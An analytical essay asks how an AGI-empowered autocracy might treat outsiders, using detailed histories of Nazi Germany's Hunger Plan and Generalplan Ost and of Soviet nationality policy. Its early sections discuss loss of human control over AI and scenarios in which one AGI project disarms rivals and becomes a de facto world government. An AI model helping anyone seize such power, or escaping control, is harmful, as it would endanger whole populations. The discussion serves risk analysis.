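# Ethnonationalist and universalist autocracies, and what each would mean for the rest of humanity

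## The question and the ideas it rests on

An autocracy is a state in which one person or a small group holds power and the population has no regular way to remove them. Autocratic rulers have given very different accounts of whom their state exists for. The leaders of Nazi Germany claimed that Germans were superior to other peoples and had a right to their neighbours' land. The leaders of the Soviet Union said they had made their revolution for the workers of every country and, in the end, for all humanity. Both governments killed millions of people, and both had rivals strong enough to keep them from ruling the world.

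Some people who study artificial intelligence think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or the still stronger systems it might help to build, might leave a future state with no such rivals. AGI means AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most capable humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and power large enough to dominate the world. If an autocracy gained that advantage, would its view of outsiders decide what happened to them? Outsiders are people who do not belong to the ruling nation, whether they live abroad, in conquered land or as minorities at home.

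In April 2025, a writer who was neither American nor Chinese posted *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* on an internet forum. The post accepts for the sake of argument that AGI will serve either the Chinese Communist Party or the US government, and asks what life would be like "as a non-citizen in each system". Many replies compared press freedom, courts, welfare policy and AI safety research in the two countries. Those are mostly facts about how a government treats its own citizens, so a foreigner can learn little from them about how either government would treat non-citizens.

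The question also assumes that the AI obeys. Researchers call a system intent-aligned if it does what its controller wants, including when the controller is a tyrant. Even this kind of alignment is not guaranteed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race between states could end with humans losing control of AI altogether, in which case the ruler's opinion of foreigners would hardly matter.

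### Who can belong

An ethnonationalist autocracy is an undemocratic state whose ideology ranks a people defined by descent above all others. A universalist autocracy is an undemocratic state whose ideology, religious or secular, claims to hold for all humanity and to benefit everyone. Calling an autocracy universalist does not imply that it is benign, since a ruler who feels sure of knowing what is good for all humanity may be willing to kill a great many people to bring it about.

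The more practical difference underlying the two ideologies is the rule that decides who belongs. Membership is closed when nothing an outsider does can meet the rule. In November 1935, a German decree under the Nuremberg Laws classified anyone with at least three Jewish grandparents as a Jew. A man with three Jewish grandparents was still a Jew under that decree even if his parents had converted, he had gone to church all his life, and he had fought for Germany in the First World War. Nothing he did could entitle him to a different classification.

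Membership is open when outsiders can qualify by adopting a creed, a language or a way of life. The Russian Soviet constitution of 1918 gave foreign workers living in Russia the political rights of Russian citizens, but it also took the vote away from priests, private traders and people who lived off hired labour.

The reason to treat this as the deeper difference is that it determines what an outsider can do to save himself. Under an open rule he can convert, learn the language or join the party. This may require terrible sacrifices, and the rulers may doubt his sincerity, but he can at least try. Under a closed rule nothing he does can make him a member, and a state that follows its own doctrine can only tolerate him beneath its own people, drive him out or kill him.

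### What could happen to outsiders

"Bad for outsiders" covers too much. A scale of seven fates, running roughly from best to worst, makes it possible to compare regimes:

1. Equal membership: outsiders have the same rights and standing as the ruling nation's own people.
2. Forced assimilation: the state makes outsiders into insiders by suppressing their language, religion or institutions.
3. Subordinate status: outsiders keep their lives and perhaps their customs, with fewer rights and no prospect of equality.
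4. Forced labour.
5. Expulsion from the land where they live.
6. Death, whether the state shoots people or starves them.
7. Deliberate lasting punishment: the state keeps people alive in order to make them suffer.

This order is rough, because many people would rather live as second-class subjects with their own religion than as equals without it, which would swap the second and third fates. The judgment also depends on the time span considered. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a forum essay by an Australian, says that Beijing might assimilate minorities brutally, but gives this little weight because nearly all of the trillions of people who might live later would belong to the majority culture anyway. That may follow if one adds up welfare over the whole future, but a Tibetan alive at the time would have good reason to give the assimilation more weight.

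Expulsion has historically meant forcing people across a border into another country. A state that ruled the world would have no such border, so it would presumably move people to worse land or confine them instead.

No regime has been able to inflict the last fate for longer than its victims' natural lives, but it belongs on the scale because some people say they want it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent agreed that if hell did not exist we should create it to punish evil people, chose "forever" as the right length for unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. Agreeing with a survey statement does not commit anyone to acting on it, and one of the researchers conceded in a comment under *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* that online surveys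 are notoriously unreliable on questions this abstract. The result is weak evidence about what anyone would do with real power, but somewhat better evidence that more than a few extremists have this wish.

### Why a ruler might spare them

Rulers can have two kinds of reason to keep outsiders alive or well. The first is instrumental. Outsiders may be useful because they grow food and pay taxes, or dangerous to harm because they may revolt or their friends abroad may retaliate. The second is intrinsic regard, the value a ruler places on outsiders' welfare for its own sake, which can be positive, zero or negative.

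Some rough bookkeeping shows how the two combine. Let *U* be what the ruler gains from having a group of outsiders alive, including the trouble avoided by not attacking them. Let *C* be the cost of keeping them, *W* their welfare, and *r* the ruler's regard for it. A ruler who thinks coldly about it lets them live when

*U* + *rW* > *C*.

When *U* is large, rulers with very different values of *r* can behave similarly, since even a ruler who doesn't care about peasants wants the harvest they produce. The worry about AI is that machines able to work and fight would shrink *U*, so a ruler's behavior would depend mainly on *r*.

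Zero and negative regard then lead rulers to treat people differently. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's warning about AI, in which an engineer with no malice towards ants floods an anthill to build a dam. The image fits a human ruler with zero regard just as well, since such a ruler kills people when they are in the way and otherwise leaves them alone. A ruler with negative regard gains something from the suffering itself. In a comment on the fanaticism essay, one of its authors similarly distinguishes "pure conquerors", who have no motive of their own to inflict eternal suffering on anybody, from fanatics, who may. A conqueror might also strike a bargain, but it is harder to see what one could offer a fanatic.

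Rulers can also be cruel for instrumental reasons. A frightened ruler represses people because they might rebel, and the Australian essay suggests that a ruler nobody could overthrow would have less reason to police what people say. The essay adds that authoritarian governments have rarely loosened control even when they were secure, which seriously weakens the suggestion.

The cases in Jonathan Leader Maynard's *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022) suggest that usefulness protects people less than the formula implies. Stalin's purge of the Red Army in the 1930s left it desperately weak when Germany invaded. Guatemala's military government massacred Maya communities while fighting a guerrilla insurgency, and many Maya joined the guerrillas as a result. Both regimes harmed themselves, but Leader Maynard argues that the perpetrators believed they were acting prudently because their ideology shaped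 whom they saw as dangerous. If he is right, ideology both sets *r* and distorts the ruler's estimate of *U*. A ruler who believes a minority is full of traitors will consider it worse than useless, however much it produces.

### Doctrine, policy and private aims

Nobody can determine *r* from a party programme, because any two of a regime's stated doctrine, its actions and its leaders' private aims can conflict. The Soviet government proclaimed the equality of nations but deported whole nationalities. A leader may also preach a doctrine for years while caring only about staying in power.

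Leader Maynard puts the deaths from mass killing since 1900 at between 80 million and 200 million, compared with 34 million soldiers killed in battle in the twentieth century. Scholars have argued for decades about how much doctrine matters in mass killing, and he sorts their views into two camps. Writers in the older tradition hold that extreme goals and hatreds drive the killing. Sceptics reply that few perpetrators seem deeply committed to any ideology. They argue that governments kill civilians because it helps them win wars or keep power, or because people follow orders and give in to peer pressure, and that the ideology is largely a pretext.

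This matters a great deal for predicting how a world-ruling autocracy would behave. If the older tradition is right, the autocracy's doctrine is the best available guide. If the sceptics are right, its circumstances are a better guide, and a state without serious rivals would at least have fewer wars to win.

Leader Maynard's own position lies in between. He argues that ideology is essential, but that the ideas that matter are mostly a radical version of ordinary thinking about security, such as the claims that these civilians are a threat, that they are guilty of crimes, and that there is no alternative. One of the six ideas he finds most important is the denial that the victims share an identity with the political community. An ethnonationalist regime's doctrine already contains much of that denial, while a universalist regime has to construct it by declaring people class enemies or foreign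 agents. The history of the twentieth century suggests that this is not especially hard.

Many regimes also mix the two types or drift from one to the other, so the labels are best treated as two ends of a spectrum, with most real governments somewhere along it. In fifteenth-century Spain, the authorities pressed Jews to become Christians, which made membership open to anyone who converted. Then some towns and church bodies began to bar the converts' descendants from office because of their Jewish ancestry. Imperial Japan promoted Asian brotherhood but ranked the Japanese above other Asians.

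### Could one AI project end up ruling the world?

This question would be of only historical interest if no state could ever gain a decisive strategic advantage. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the case that one could. Whoever builds AGI first must decide whom it obeys, and the obvious answer is the people who run the project. If AGI then speeds up AI research enough, it soon leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The project could automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It would then be a de facto world government, and could choose whether to hand power back.

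Conquest has usually involved war, which kills people whatever the victor thinks of them. A bloodless conquest would leave nearly everyone alive on the first day, and what happened to outsiders after that would depend on what the victor wanted.

Forethought's conditions are that the burst of AI progress is fast and lasts, and that the project can manage it without relying much on outsiders. A private company is the least likely winner, since its own government can watch it and take it over. A state is harder to stop, though other countries could still threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until it shared the technology. Forethought calls this picture speculative and describes the note as closer to work in progress than to its usual publications.

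The note's remedy for autocracy is a coalition of democracies. A footnote in its forum version, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, gives the reasoning in numbers. If any one democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and all *n* countries would have to agree, the chance falls to 0.2 to the power *n*, or 0.16 percent for four countries. This calculation holds only if each leader's chance of wanting autocracy is independent of the others'. Allied governments tend to face the same crises and political fashions at the same time, so the true figure would probably be a good deal higher.

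Military force is only one route to global dominance. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the leading country could grow its economy until all others were negligible, without breaking any international norm. A great power has a large head start. A country with a fifth of the world's output would match all the others combined if its output quadrupled while theirs stayed the same.

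*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, modelled such a contest between a leader and a follower. In about a fifth of 4,000 simulated runs, the follower caught up or was on course to. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. These shares are not estimates of real-world probability, because Sytsma drew the model's parameters evenly from wide ranges, and about five-eighths of the range for the parameter that governs the technology gap already makes a lead self-reinforcing. The simulations show that runaway dominance is possible under many assumptions, but they provide little evidence about which assumptions are true. Sytsma adds that economic dominance would not by itself let a country coerce others.

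Many sceptics doubt that last step. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A government would still have to convert AGI into wealth and military power at a bearable cost, and might sometimes fail. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent attacker. Others expect espionage to erode any lead.

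Rendall and colleagues are not much reassured by nuclear deterrence. They suggest that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair reply to anyone who is certain that the deterrent would hold, but it gives no reason to be certain that it would fail. The dispute depends largely on how fast and how concentrated AI progress proves to be, which neither side can yet show.

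How long an autocracy stays dominant matters to outsiders as much as how powerful it is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a position that lets a state get its way by every means of power and that the state can keep indefinitely. German rule over the occupied parts of the Soviet Union lasted about three years because other states ended it. Researchers use "lock-in" for a state of affairs that preserves one set of values or rulers for a very long time, and under lock-in no foreign army would come to end the regime's rule.

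Governments may act before any of this is settled. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, fear of such an outcome might be enough to make a rival accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, see the same danger in an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will win permanently. They argue that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster along the way.

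## Nazi Germany's plans for eastern Europe

Unlike most conquerors, Nazi Germany left a substantial record of what it would have done after a complete victory. For a year or two its officials thought they had nearly won, and they began to plan for the decades afterwards. Between 1940 and 1943 they drafted plans for the lands to Germany's east, with figures for how many people would settle there, stay on as labourers, leave or starve.

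These plans are among the best evidence available of what an autocracy with closed membership would do to outsiders if nobody could stop it. But they were only drafts, some written by rival offices, and Germany carried out a small part of them before it lost the war. What officials wrote should therefore be described separately from what they did.

### The Hunger Plan

Germany could not feed itself in 1941. It had relied on imported food before the war, Britain's blockade now cut off those imports, and most of the countries Germany had occupied were food importers too. Hitler and the people around him believed that hunger at home had contributed to Germany's defeat in the First World War. Herbert Backe, the state secretary (the top civil servant) in the food ministry, told Hitler that Germany could get the food it needed from the Soviet Union.

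Ukraine and the rest of the southern black-earth belt grew more grain than their inhabitants ate, while the north, including Moscow and Leningrad, grew less and lived partly on southern grain. Soviet industrialisation had added many millions of city-dwellers who depended on this supply. Backe counted 20 to 30 million people as "surplus" and reasoned that if the German army cut off the supply, German soldiers and civilians could eat their grain. At roughly 200 kilograms per person, cutting off 30 million people would free about 6 million tonnes a year.

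On 2 May 1941, seven weeks before the invasion, Backe and other officials met to discuss the economics of the campaign. According to the minutes, Germany could continue the war only if Russia fed all the German armed forces in the war's third year, and *zig Millionen* (tens of millions) of people would starve as a result. The English text in Harvard Law School's *Memorandum on the economic consequences of the invasion of the Soviet Union* understates this as "many millions". The minutes then cover the priority of oilseeds over grain and which factories should reopen. Three weeks later, agricultural officials wrote in their guidelines for the occupation that tens of millions of people would become superfluous and would have to die or move to Siberia. They added that saving these people with southern grain would make it harder for Germany to hold out.

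Historians disagree about what the meeting of 2 May 1941 decided. Alex Kay compares it to the Wannsee Conference of January 1942, at which officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, and argues that the leading civil servants and officers present agreed on mass starvation. Arnold and Lübbers (2007), in *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht*, reply that no attendance list survives, that the minutes record a demand by Backe rather than a joint decision, and that Hitler never signed the directive on the agenda. General Georg Thomas, who called the meeting, wanted to keep Soviet farms and factories running so that Germany could exploit them for longer.

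Even so, Arnold and Lübbers write that Backe could have made such a demand only on Hitler's instructions, and that Hitler had accepted that taking the food would kill millions of people. If they are right, some of the generals were less committed to the plan than Kay thinks, but the intention at the top of the regime is not in dispute.

Germany carried out much less than Backe had proposed. The army lacked the men to seal off whole cities and regions, and starving cities might have revolted. By the end of 1941, with the advance stalled, officials had given up on starving the entire population of large areas. Hunger still killed about a million people in besieged Leningrad, about 80,000 in occupied Kharkov, and enormous numbers of prisoners of war. The historian Timothy Snyder estimates that the Germans starved 4.2 million Soviet citizens to death, including the prisoners. That is between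 a seventh and a fifth of Backe's "surplus" population. Military weakness explains most of the gap, and there is little sign that anyone in charge reconsidered out of concern for the victims.

The harvest and the blockade caused a real food shortage, and the regime decided who would go hungry according to its ranking of peoples. In occupied Poland in mid-1941, the official daily ration was 2,613 kilocalories for Germans, 699 for Poles and 184 for Jews in the ghettos. Nobody could live for long on either of the lower rations without smuggling or the black market. Someone who doubts that ideology causes mass killing could argue that any government in this position would have let somebody go hungry, but the shortage does not explain why the rations followed that ranking.

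### Five versions of a plan for the peace

Generalplan Ost, the "General Plan for the East", was mainly a plan for after the war, whereas the Hunger Plan was meant to help Germany win it. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, took charge of Germanising conquered territory in October 1939 and made Konrad Meyer, a Berlin professor of agriculture, his chief planner. Heinemann, Oberkrome and colleagues count five versions of the plan in *Wissenschaft, Planung, Vertreibung*, a German Research Foundation exhibition catalogue. Four came from Himmler's settlement office, where Meyer worked, and one from the Reich Security Main Office, which ran the SS's police and intelligence services.

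The early 1940 version covered only the western Polish provinces that Germany had annexed. According to the historian Christoph Kamissek on the German history-education website Lernen aus der Geschichte, Himmler's planners wanted to deport 3.4 million Polish citizens and replace them with a similar number of Germans. In mid-July 1941, three weeks after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Meyer gave Himmler a new plan that also covered the rest of occupied Poland and the regions to its east.

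The Reich Security Main Office produced the most extreme version of the plan in the second half of 1941, while its staff expected a quick victory. This version would have moved the edge of German settlement 1,000 kilometres east and brought in about 10 million Germans over 30 years. The planners counted 45 million people already living there, and wanted to remove 31 million of them and keep the other 14 million as forced labourers.

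Meyer's version of June 1942 is the one people usually mean by "Generalplan Ost". It called for 4.8 million settlers over 25 years, in three large settlement districts and a chain of 36 fortified outposts. It appeared much milder towards the inhabitants. Meyer dropped mass deportation and proposed moving people within the conquered territory and giving them ownership of land from Soviet collective and state farms. The more capable could rise socially. He proposed this only because he thought Germany could not manage without the local population's cooperation and so had to pacify them.

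*Wissenschaft, Planung, Umvolkung* (2003), a lecture by the historian Isabel Heinemann, compares the existing population with the one planned in the population tables and finds large numbers of people missing. The Leningrad region alone was to have 3 million fewer inhabitants, and Meyer did not explain where these people would go. The plan does not use words such as "starvation" and "extermination", which made it easier for him to tell an American court in Nuremberg after the war that he had only been doing theoretical planning for peacetime. The judges acquitted him of war crimes and crimes against humanity, and by 1956 he was a professor again, in Hanover.

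After reading the June 1942 plan, Himmler asked the planners to add Bohemia and Moravia, Alsace-Lorraine and parts of Slovenia, to make Estonia, Latvia and the whole of occupied Poland completely German, and to finish in 20 years. Meyer's staff never completed this larger "General Settlement Plan". Germany was losing ground, and there were far fewer willing settlers than the planners had assumed. Work officially stopped in the second half of 1943.

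The planners' aims therefore grew with Germany's conquests and sometimes ran ahead of them. This suggests that an ethnonationalist autocracy may not be satisfied with the land it first demands. But the shortage of settlers suggests that a regime that admits people only by descent may have too few of them to fill a continent, let alone the world. It might then leave distant peoples where they were, though they would have no say in how it ruled them.

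During the war, Germany carried out only a small part of what the planners intended. Heinemann and colleagues report that in occupied Poland the German authorities settled more than 700,000 Germans in the annexed provinces, drove about 800,000 non-Jewish Poles from their homes, took about 1.7 million people to Germany as forced labourers, and abducted between 20,000 and 50,000 children to raise as Germans. They also murdered 3 million Polish Jews.

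Support for the planning extended well beyond a few fanatics in the SS. The German Research Foundation, then as now the country's main funder of academic research, spent 510,000 Reichsmarks on the work between 1941 and 1945. The team included Walter Christaller, a geographer whose theory of how towns are distributed is still influential. Heinemann (2021), in *Raumordnung im Nationalsozialismus*, argues that these men took part willingly, out of conviction and to advance their careers, and that even people who were not radical Nazis could share their view that some of Europe's peoples were worth more than others. If so, the regime did not need many radical Nazis to produce detailed plans for removing millions of people.

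### How far to trust the percentages

No copy of the 1941 draft by the Reich Security Main Office has survived. Historians know its contents mainly from an April 1942 commentary by Erhard Wetzel, a racial expert in the Ministry for the Occupied Eastern Territories, which competed with the SS for control of the region. The figures are therefore second-hand, and they come from a critic who doubted the population counts behind them. He noted that the figures made sense only if one assumed that the 5 to 6 million Jews in the area would already be gone.

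Modern accounts of the plan often present the shares below as one list, but some of the shares are much better supported than others.

| People | Share the planners meant to remove | How reliable the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Poles | 80–85%, up to about 20 million | Fairly good as a report of the lost draft, less good as a headcount |
| Belarusians | 75% | Fairly good, with the same doubt about the headcount |
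| Ukrainians | 65% | Fairly good for western Ukraine only; some writers wrongly apply it to all Ukrainians |
| Czechs | 50% | Moderate; it matches Hitler's view in 1940 that about half of all Czechs could become German |
| Estonians and Latvians | About 50% | Weak; Wetzel considered Germanising all Estonians and many Latvians, and Himmler later wanted both countries completely German |
| Lithuanians | 85% | Weak as a number, though Wetzel and Himmler both ranked Lithuanians below the other Baltic peoples |
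| Latgalians, in eastern Latvia | 100% | Weak, since it conflicts with Himmler's later order for the whole of Latvia |
| Russians | 70–80 million people | Very weak; the number is far larger than the 45 million inhabitants in the 1941 draft, so it cannot come from the same calculation |

The Polish and Belarusian figures, at least, fit the total, since 20 million Poles and the 5 to 6 million Belarusians the planners had in mind would make up most of the 31 million. The ranking of the peoples is also more certain than the exact percentages. Officials disagreed about how many Latvians were acceptable, but not about whether Latvians ranked above Poles.

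### Who could become German

These percentages seem to contradict the idea that membership was closed, since the plans would have let 15 or 20 percent of Poles and half of all Czechs stay and become German.

Poles could not qualify as German through anything they did. Examiners from the SS's Race and Settlement Main Office looked at people's height, build, noses, cheekbones, skin, eyes and hair. When a Pole passed, the examiners said he must have German ancestors whom his family had forgotten. They saw themselves as recovering lost Germans, so they could still hold that being German depended on descent. A Pole who spoke perfect German and admired Hitler could fail, while a child who spoke only Polish could pass, and the authorities might then take that child from its parents.

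Heinemann and colleagues report that by the end of 1944, SS examiners had screened about 1.2 million ethnic Germans from outside Germany and 1.5 million people of other nationalities. In Poland, the authorities also entered 2.8 million people on a "German People's List", which graded them in four categories by how suitable for Germanisation they seemed. Even people who already counted as German by ancestry had to prove their racial quality before they could settle in the east.

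The ranking also covered western Europeans. Nazi race theorists regarded Danes, Dutch and Norwegians as fellow "Germanic" peoples, and Meyer included Germanic settlers from abroad among those who might farm the conquered east. Denmark kept its king, parliament and government until August 1943. Dutch, Belgian and French prisoners of war died in German captivity at a tiny fraction of the rate for Soviet prisoners.

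Some of this mildness had other causes. Germany wanted western factories in working order and had no plans to clear the Netherlands for German farmers. It also needed the workers in the Czech lands, so it never carried out the idea of sending the "unsuitable" half of the Czechs to Siberia. Even in the Netherlands, as many as 22,000 people died in the famine of 1944–45, after the Germans blocked food transports.

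Comparing Jews with other civilians in the Netherlands separates the effect of descent from that of these economic causes. Both groups lived in the same cities, spoke the same language and worked in the same economy. The Germans murdered about 100,000 of the country's 140,000 Jews, while most other Dutch civilians survived the occupation.

### The shortage of workers

By December 1941, the German army had captured about 3.2 million Soviet soldiers. By the start of February 1942, about 2 million of them had died, mostly from hunger, but also from shootings and forced marches. Guards kept many of the prisoners in open fields through the autumn with almost no food.

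Some historians, following Christian Streit, argue that German planners deliberately made no provision for feeding Soviet prisoners of war. Arnold and Lübbers consider this view disproved. Still, the deaths are hard to attribute to surprise at the number of prisoners, because the planning staffs had expected up to 2 million in the first eight weeks. Germany had taken about as many prisoners in France the year before and had kept nearly all of them alive.

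The policy began to change when Germany failed to win quickly. Germany had to keep millions of men at the front, and its mines, farms and arms factories ran short of workers. On 31 October 1941, Hitler ordered the large-scale use of Soviet prisoners as labour. The order came too late for most of those already in the camps. In February 1942 Werner Mansfeld, a senior labour official, complained about the waste of labour, saying that 3.9 million Soviet prisoners had been available and only 1.1 million remained.

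In March 1942 Hitler put Fritz Sauckel, a Nazi regional leader, in charge of finding workers. In his programme of 20 April, which German History Intersections reproduces in part, Sauckel wrote that a machine can do only as much as its fuel, oil and maintenance allow, and that a human being needs still more care, even one "of a primitive kind and race". His opinion of such people had not improved, but he wanted them fed because they had become useful. By August 1944, about 7.6 million foreign civilians and prisoners were working in Germany, most of them under compulsion.

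The change was only partial. Another 1.3 million Soviet prisoners died between February 1942 and the end of the war, bringing the total to about 3.3 million of the 5.7 million captured. Average monthly deaths fell from roughly 270,000 to about 35,000, partly because far fewer prisoners were left. Eastern workers got worse food than western ones, and from 1943 the SS worked many of its camp prisoners to death.

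So economic need could save outsiders whom the regime despised, even though its doctrine had not changed. But the need arose because Germany was failing to win. If the Soviet Union had collapsed in autumn 1941, as Hitler expected, German soldiers could have gone home to their jobs, and the remaining prisoners would have been worth less to the regime. A victorious Germany would still have wanted some foreign labour, since its planners counted on millions of forced labourers to build roads, farms and towns in the east, but they did not need everyone who lived there.

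### The murder of Jews who could work

Being useful as workers protected Jews much less. The Germans had been systematically murdering Soviet Jews since the summer of 1941, and they extended the killing across Europe while Sauckel was searching for workers. About two-thirds of the Jewish victims died between March 1942 and February 1943, according to *Korherr-Bericht über die Vernichtungsstatistiken der Endlösung der Judenfrage*, German History in Documents and Images' introduction to a statistical report that Himmler commissioned.

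German officials knew that killing Jews deprived them of workers they needed for the war. In November 1941, Hinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic region and part of Belarus, asked his ministry in Berlin whether he should kill all Jews regardless of economic interests, such as the army's need for skilled Jewish workers in its arms workshops. The ministry replied in December that economic considerations should play no part. In September 1942 Curt von Gienanth, the army's commander in occupied Poland, protested that the region's industry employed about 300,000 Jews, of whom 100,000 were skilled, and that removing them at once would damage war production. Gienanth lost his post, and Himmler answered in October that the army could keep some Jewish workers in SS-run camps for the time being, but that they too would have to disappear one day, in accordance with Hitler's wish.

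Germany's need for labour sometimes delayed the killing. The Łódź ghetto lasted until August 1944 because its workshops supplied the army, and at Auschwitz the SS selected some new arrivals for labour and sent the rest straight to the gas chambers. Some of these workers were still alive when the Allies arrived, but the regime had not intended to let them, or the Soviet prisoners, live once it could replace them.

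Economics arguably helped to cause the killing. Food was short in 1942, and every death in the ghettos meant one less person to feed. In his account for Lernen aus der Geschichte, Kamissek adds that the SS, as part of the settlement programme, had uprooted huge numbers of people to make room for Germans and could not house or feed them, which contributed to the decision to murder Jews on the spot instead of deporting them farther east. These pressures help to explain the timing, but not why Sauckel went on bringing in Ukrainians and Poles, whom Germany also had to feed, while the SS killed trained Jewish workers who were already in their jobs.

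Leader Maynard argues that ideology can distort a ruler's judgment of who is useful. The Nazi leadership is a good example, since it believed that Jews had caused Germany's defeat in 1918 and were directing its enemies.

### Kill, enslave or expel

The regime meant to leave no Jews alive in the territory it ruled. Its intentions for Slavs are harder to establish, and historians describe the same figures very differently. Kamissek writes that the 1941 planners wanted to expel 31 million people. In her 2003 lecture, Heinemann describes this as a calculation that at least 31 million Slavs would be annihilated. The exhibition catalogue she wrote with colleagues three years later uses the phrase "deported or murdered".

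Several documents support the view that the regime wanted to subjugate the Slavs, not kill them all. In a secret memorandum of May 1940, reproduced in translation in Jewish Virtual Library's *Himmler on the Treatment of Ethnic Groups and Jews in the East*, Himmler proposed dividing the eastern population into as many small peoples as possible. He also rejected the physical extermination of a people as "un-German and impossible". In the June 1942 plan, Meyer estimated that the annexed Polish provinces would have about 7.2 million inhabitants and that 4 million Germans would be enough to make the provinces German. He counted a province as German if Germans owned the land and held the better jobs, so more than 3 million other people could have stayed on beneath them.

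Wetzel wrote that Germany could not liquidate the Poles as it was liquidating the Jews. Such a crime, he argued, would burden the German people far into the future and turn other nations against them, because neighbouring peoples would expect the same treatment. These reasons are mostly instrumental, and they depend on there being other nations whose opinion matters. A state that dominated the world would have less reason to worry about what other nations thought.

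The Hunger Plan, the people missing from Meyer's tables and the 2 million prisoners who died in the first winter are evidence on the other side. Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, an SS general, testified after the war that Himmler had spoken of 20 to 30 million Slavs and Jews dying through fighting and hunger. Bach-Zelewski was trying to stay on good terms with the prosecutors, so his testimony alone would be weak evidence, but his number is close to Backe's. Himmler's scruples of 1940 are also poor evidence of what he would have done later, because within two years he was overseeing the kind of extermination he had called impossible.

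Mass expulsion would itself have killed many people, because nobody planned housing or food in Siberia for tens of millions of deportees. By one account, German officials expected about 30 million of 80 million Russians to die while being driven beyond the Urals. Kamissek argues from the brutality of the wartime deportations that the authorities intended hunger, disease and forced labour to kill many of the deportees on the way. Some modern estimates put the deaths from a fully executed plan at more than 60 million, but they depend on guesses about mortality and on which version of the plan Germany would have followed. In 2021 Heinemann wrote more cautiously of several million murders.

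In November 1942 the SS began to clear land for German farmers around Zamość, in south-eastern Poland. On 7 December Wilhelm Hagen, a German doctor who ran public health in Warsaw, wrote to Hitler that an official at a meeting on tuberculosis had told him of a plan to resettle 200,000 Poles. According to Hagen, the authorities intended to kill, or were considering killing, a third of them, 70,000 old people and children under ten, in the same way as the Jews. Holocaust Controversies (2019), a history blog, reproduces the letter. Nobody carried out this mass killing of Poles who were too old or too young to work, but the SS expelled about 50,000 people from the area, and about 8,000 people died in the Germanisation campaign.

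Kamissek doubts that the Nazis ever had a fixed master plan. He thinks officials improvised, ran into problems of their own making, and chose harsher measures each time under the pressure of war. If he is right, a regime that had won without a war might have been less murderous. The timing only weakly supports this, because planners proposed starving tens of millions of people and removing 31 million when they still expected a quick victory, before the defeats that are supposed to have radicalised them.

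## The Soviet Union's treatment of foreign peoples and national minorities

Many of the peoples whom Nazi officials wanted to remove from eastern Europe lived under Soviet rule before the German invasion and again after it. The Bolsheviks, the Communists who took power in Russia in 1917, had no doctrine that ranked peoples by descent. In their first decade they did more for small nations' languages than most governments of the time. But from the mid-1930s they shot or deported hundreds of thousands of people largely because of their nationality. Soviet treatment of outsiders therefore roughly matched Soviet doctrine in some years and drastically departed from it in others.

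### Class as the dividing line

In Marxist theory, workers everywhere shared the same interests, and their enemies were the people who lived off their labour. The Bolsheviks therefore expected to find friends and enemies in every nation, including their own. In 1919 they founded the Communist International, or Comintern, which directed foreign Communist parties from Moscow. They hoped for revolutions in Germany and elsewhere within a few years, but those revolutions failed, leaving the Soviet Union surrounded by governments its leaders considered hostile.

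Nearly half of the Soviet Union's own people were not Russian. Lenin and Stalin thought that the tsars had made nationalism popular by suppressing it, and that giving each people the outward forms of nationhood would disarm it. According to Terry Martin's *The Origins of Soviet Ethnic Cleansing* (1998), every nationality, however small, got its own territory, schools and leaders. The state created written languages for dozens of peoples who had none, and officials discouraged assimilation even among people who wanted it. About a hundred nationalities had territories of some kind, from large republics to several thousand townships with a few thousand inhabitants or fewer.

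The policy sometimes favoured small nations at Russians' expense. Under the tsars, Slavic peasants had settled on land that Kazakh nomads used. In 1921 and 1922 the Soviet authorities tried to reverse some of this by removing illegal settlers, but Moscow soon lost control. Armed parties attacked settlers' villages and drove whole Russian communities out into the frost at a day's notice. Kazakhstan's Russian population fell by 19.5 percent. The expulsions were brutal, but they removed settlers for the benefit of the native population, the reverse of what Generalplan Ost intended.

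Soviet leaders also had selfish reasons for their generosity. Finns, Belarusians, Ukrainians and Romanians lived on both sides of the western frontier, and they hoped that treating a minority well at home would win over its relatives abroad. Martin calls this the Piedmont Principle, after the state around which Italy united in the nineteenth century. In 1925 the Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Communist Party, ordered officials to give minorities near the western border more national schools and territories than minorities elsewhere. The policy worked for a time, and many Ukrainians in Poland came to admire Soviet Ukraine.

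The Bolsheviks meant separate nations to be temporary and expected them to merge once they reached communism. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Empire of Nations*, the historian Francine Hirsch says that they pursued "state-sponsored evolutionism", an attempt to hurry every people through the stages of history that led to communism. They valued Kazakh schools, for example, partly as a quicker way to turn Kazakhs into communists.

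### The famine of 1932–33

In 1929 Stalin began forcing the country's peasants onto collective farms, where the state could take their grain more easily. The police deported or shot many of those the state labelled "kulaks", meaning supposedly rich peasants. Output fell, and the harvest of 1932 was too small to feed the country. Martin writes that Stalin decided to feed the cities by taking as much grain as possible from the villages, and that the famine was therefore worst in the grain-growing regions.

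Most estimates of deaths in the Soviet famine of the early 1930s lie between 5.5 and 8 million. About 3.9 million people died in Ukraine, according to a widely used demographic estimate. About 1.5 million died in Kazakhstan, where the state had seized the nomads' herds and forced them to settle. Most of the dead there were Kazakhs, and more than a third of all Kazakhs in the Soviet Union died.

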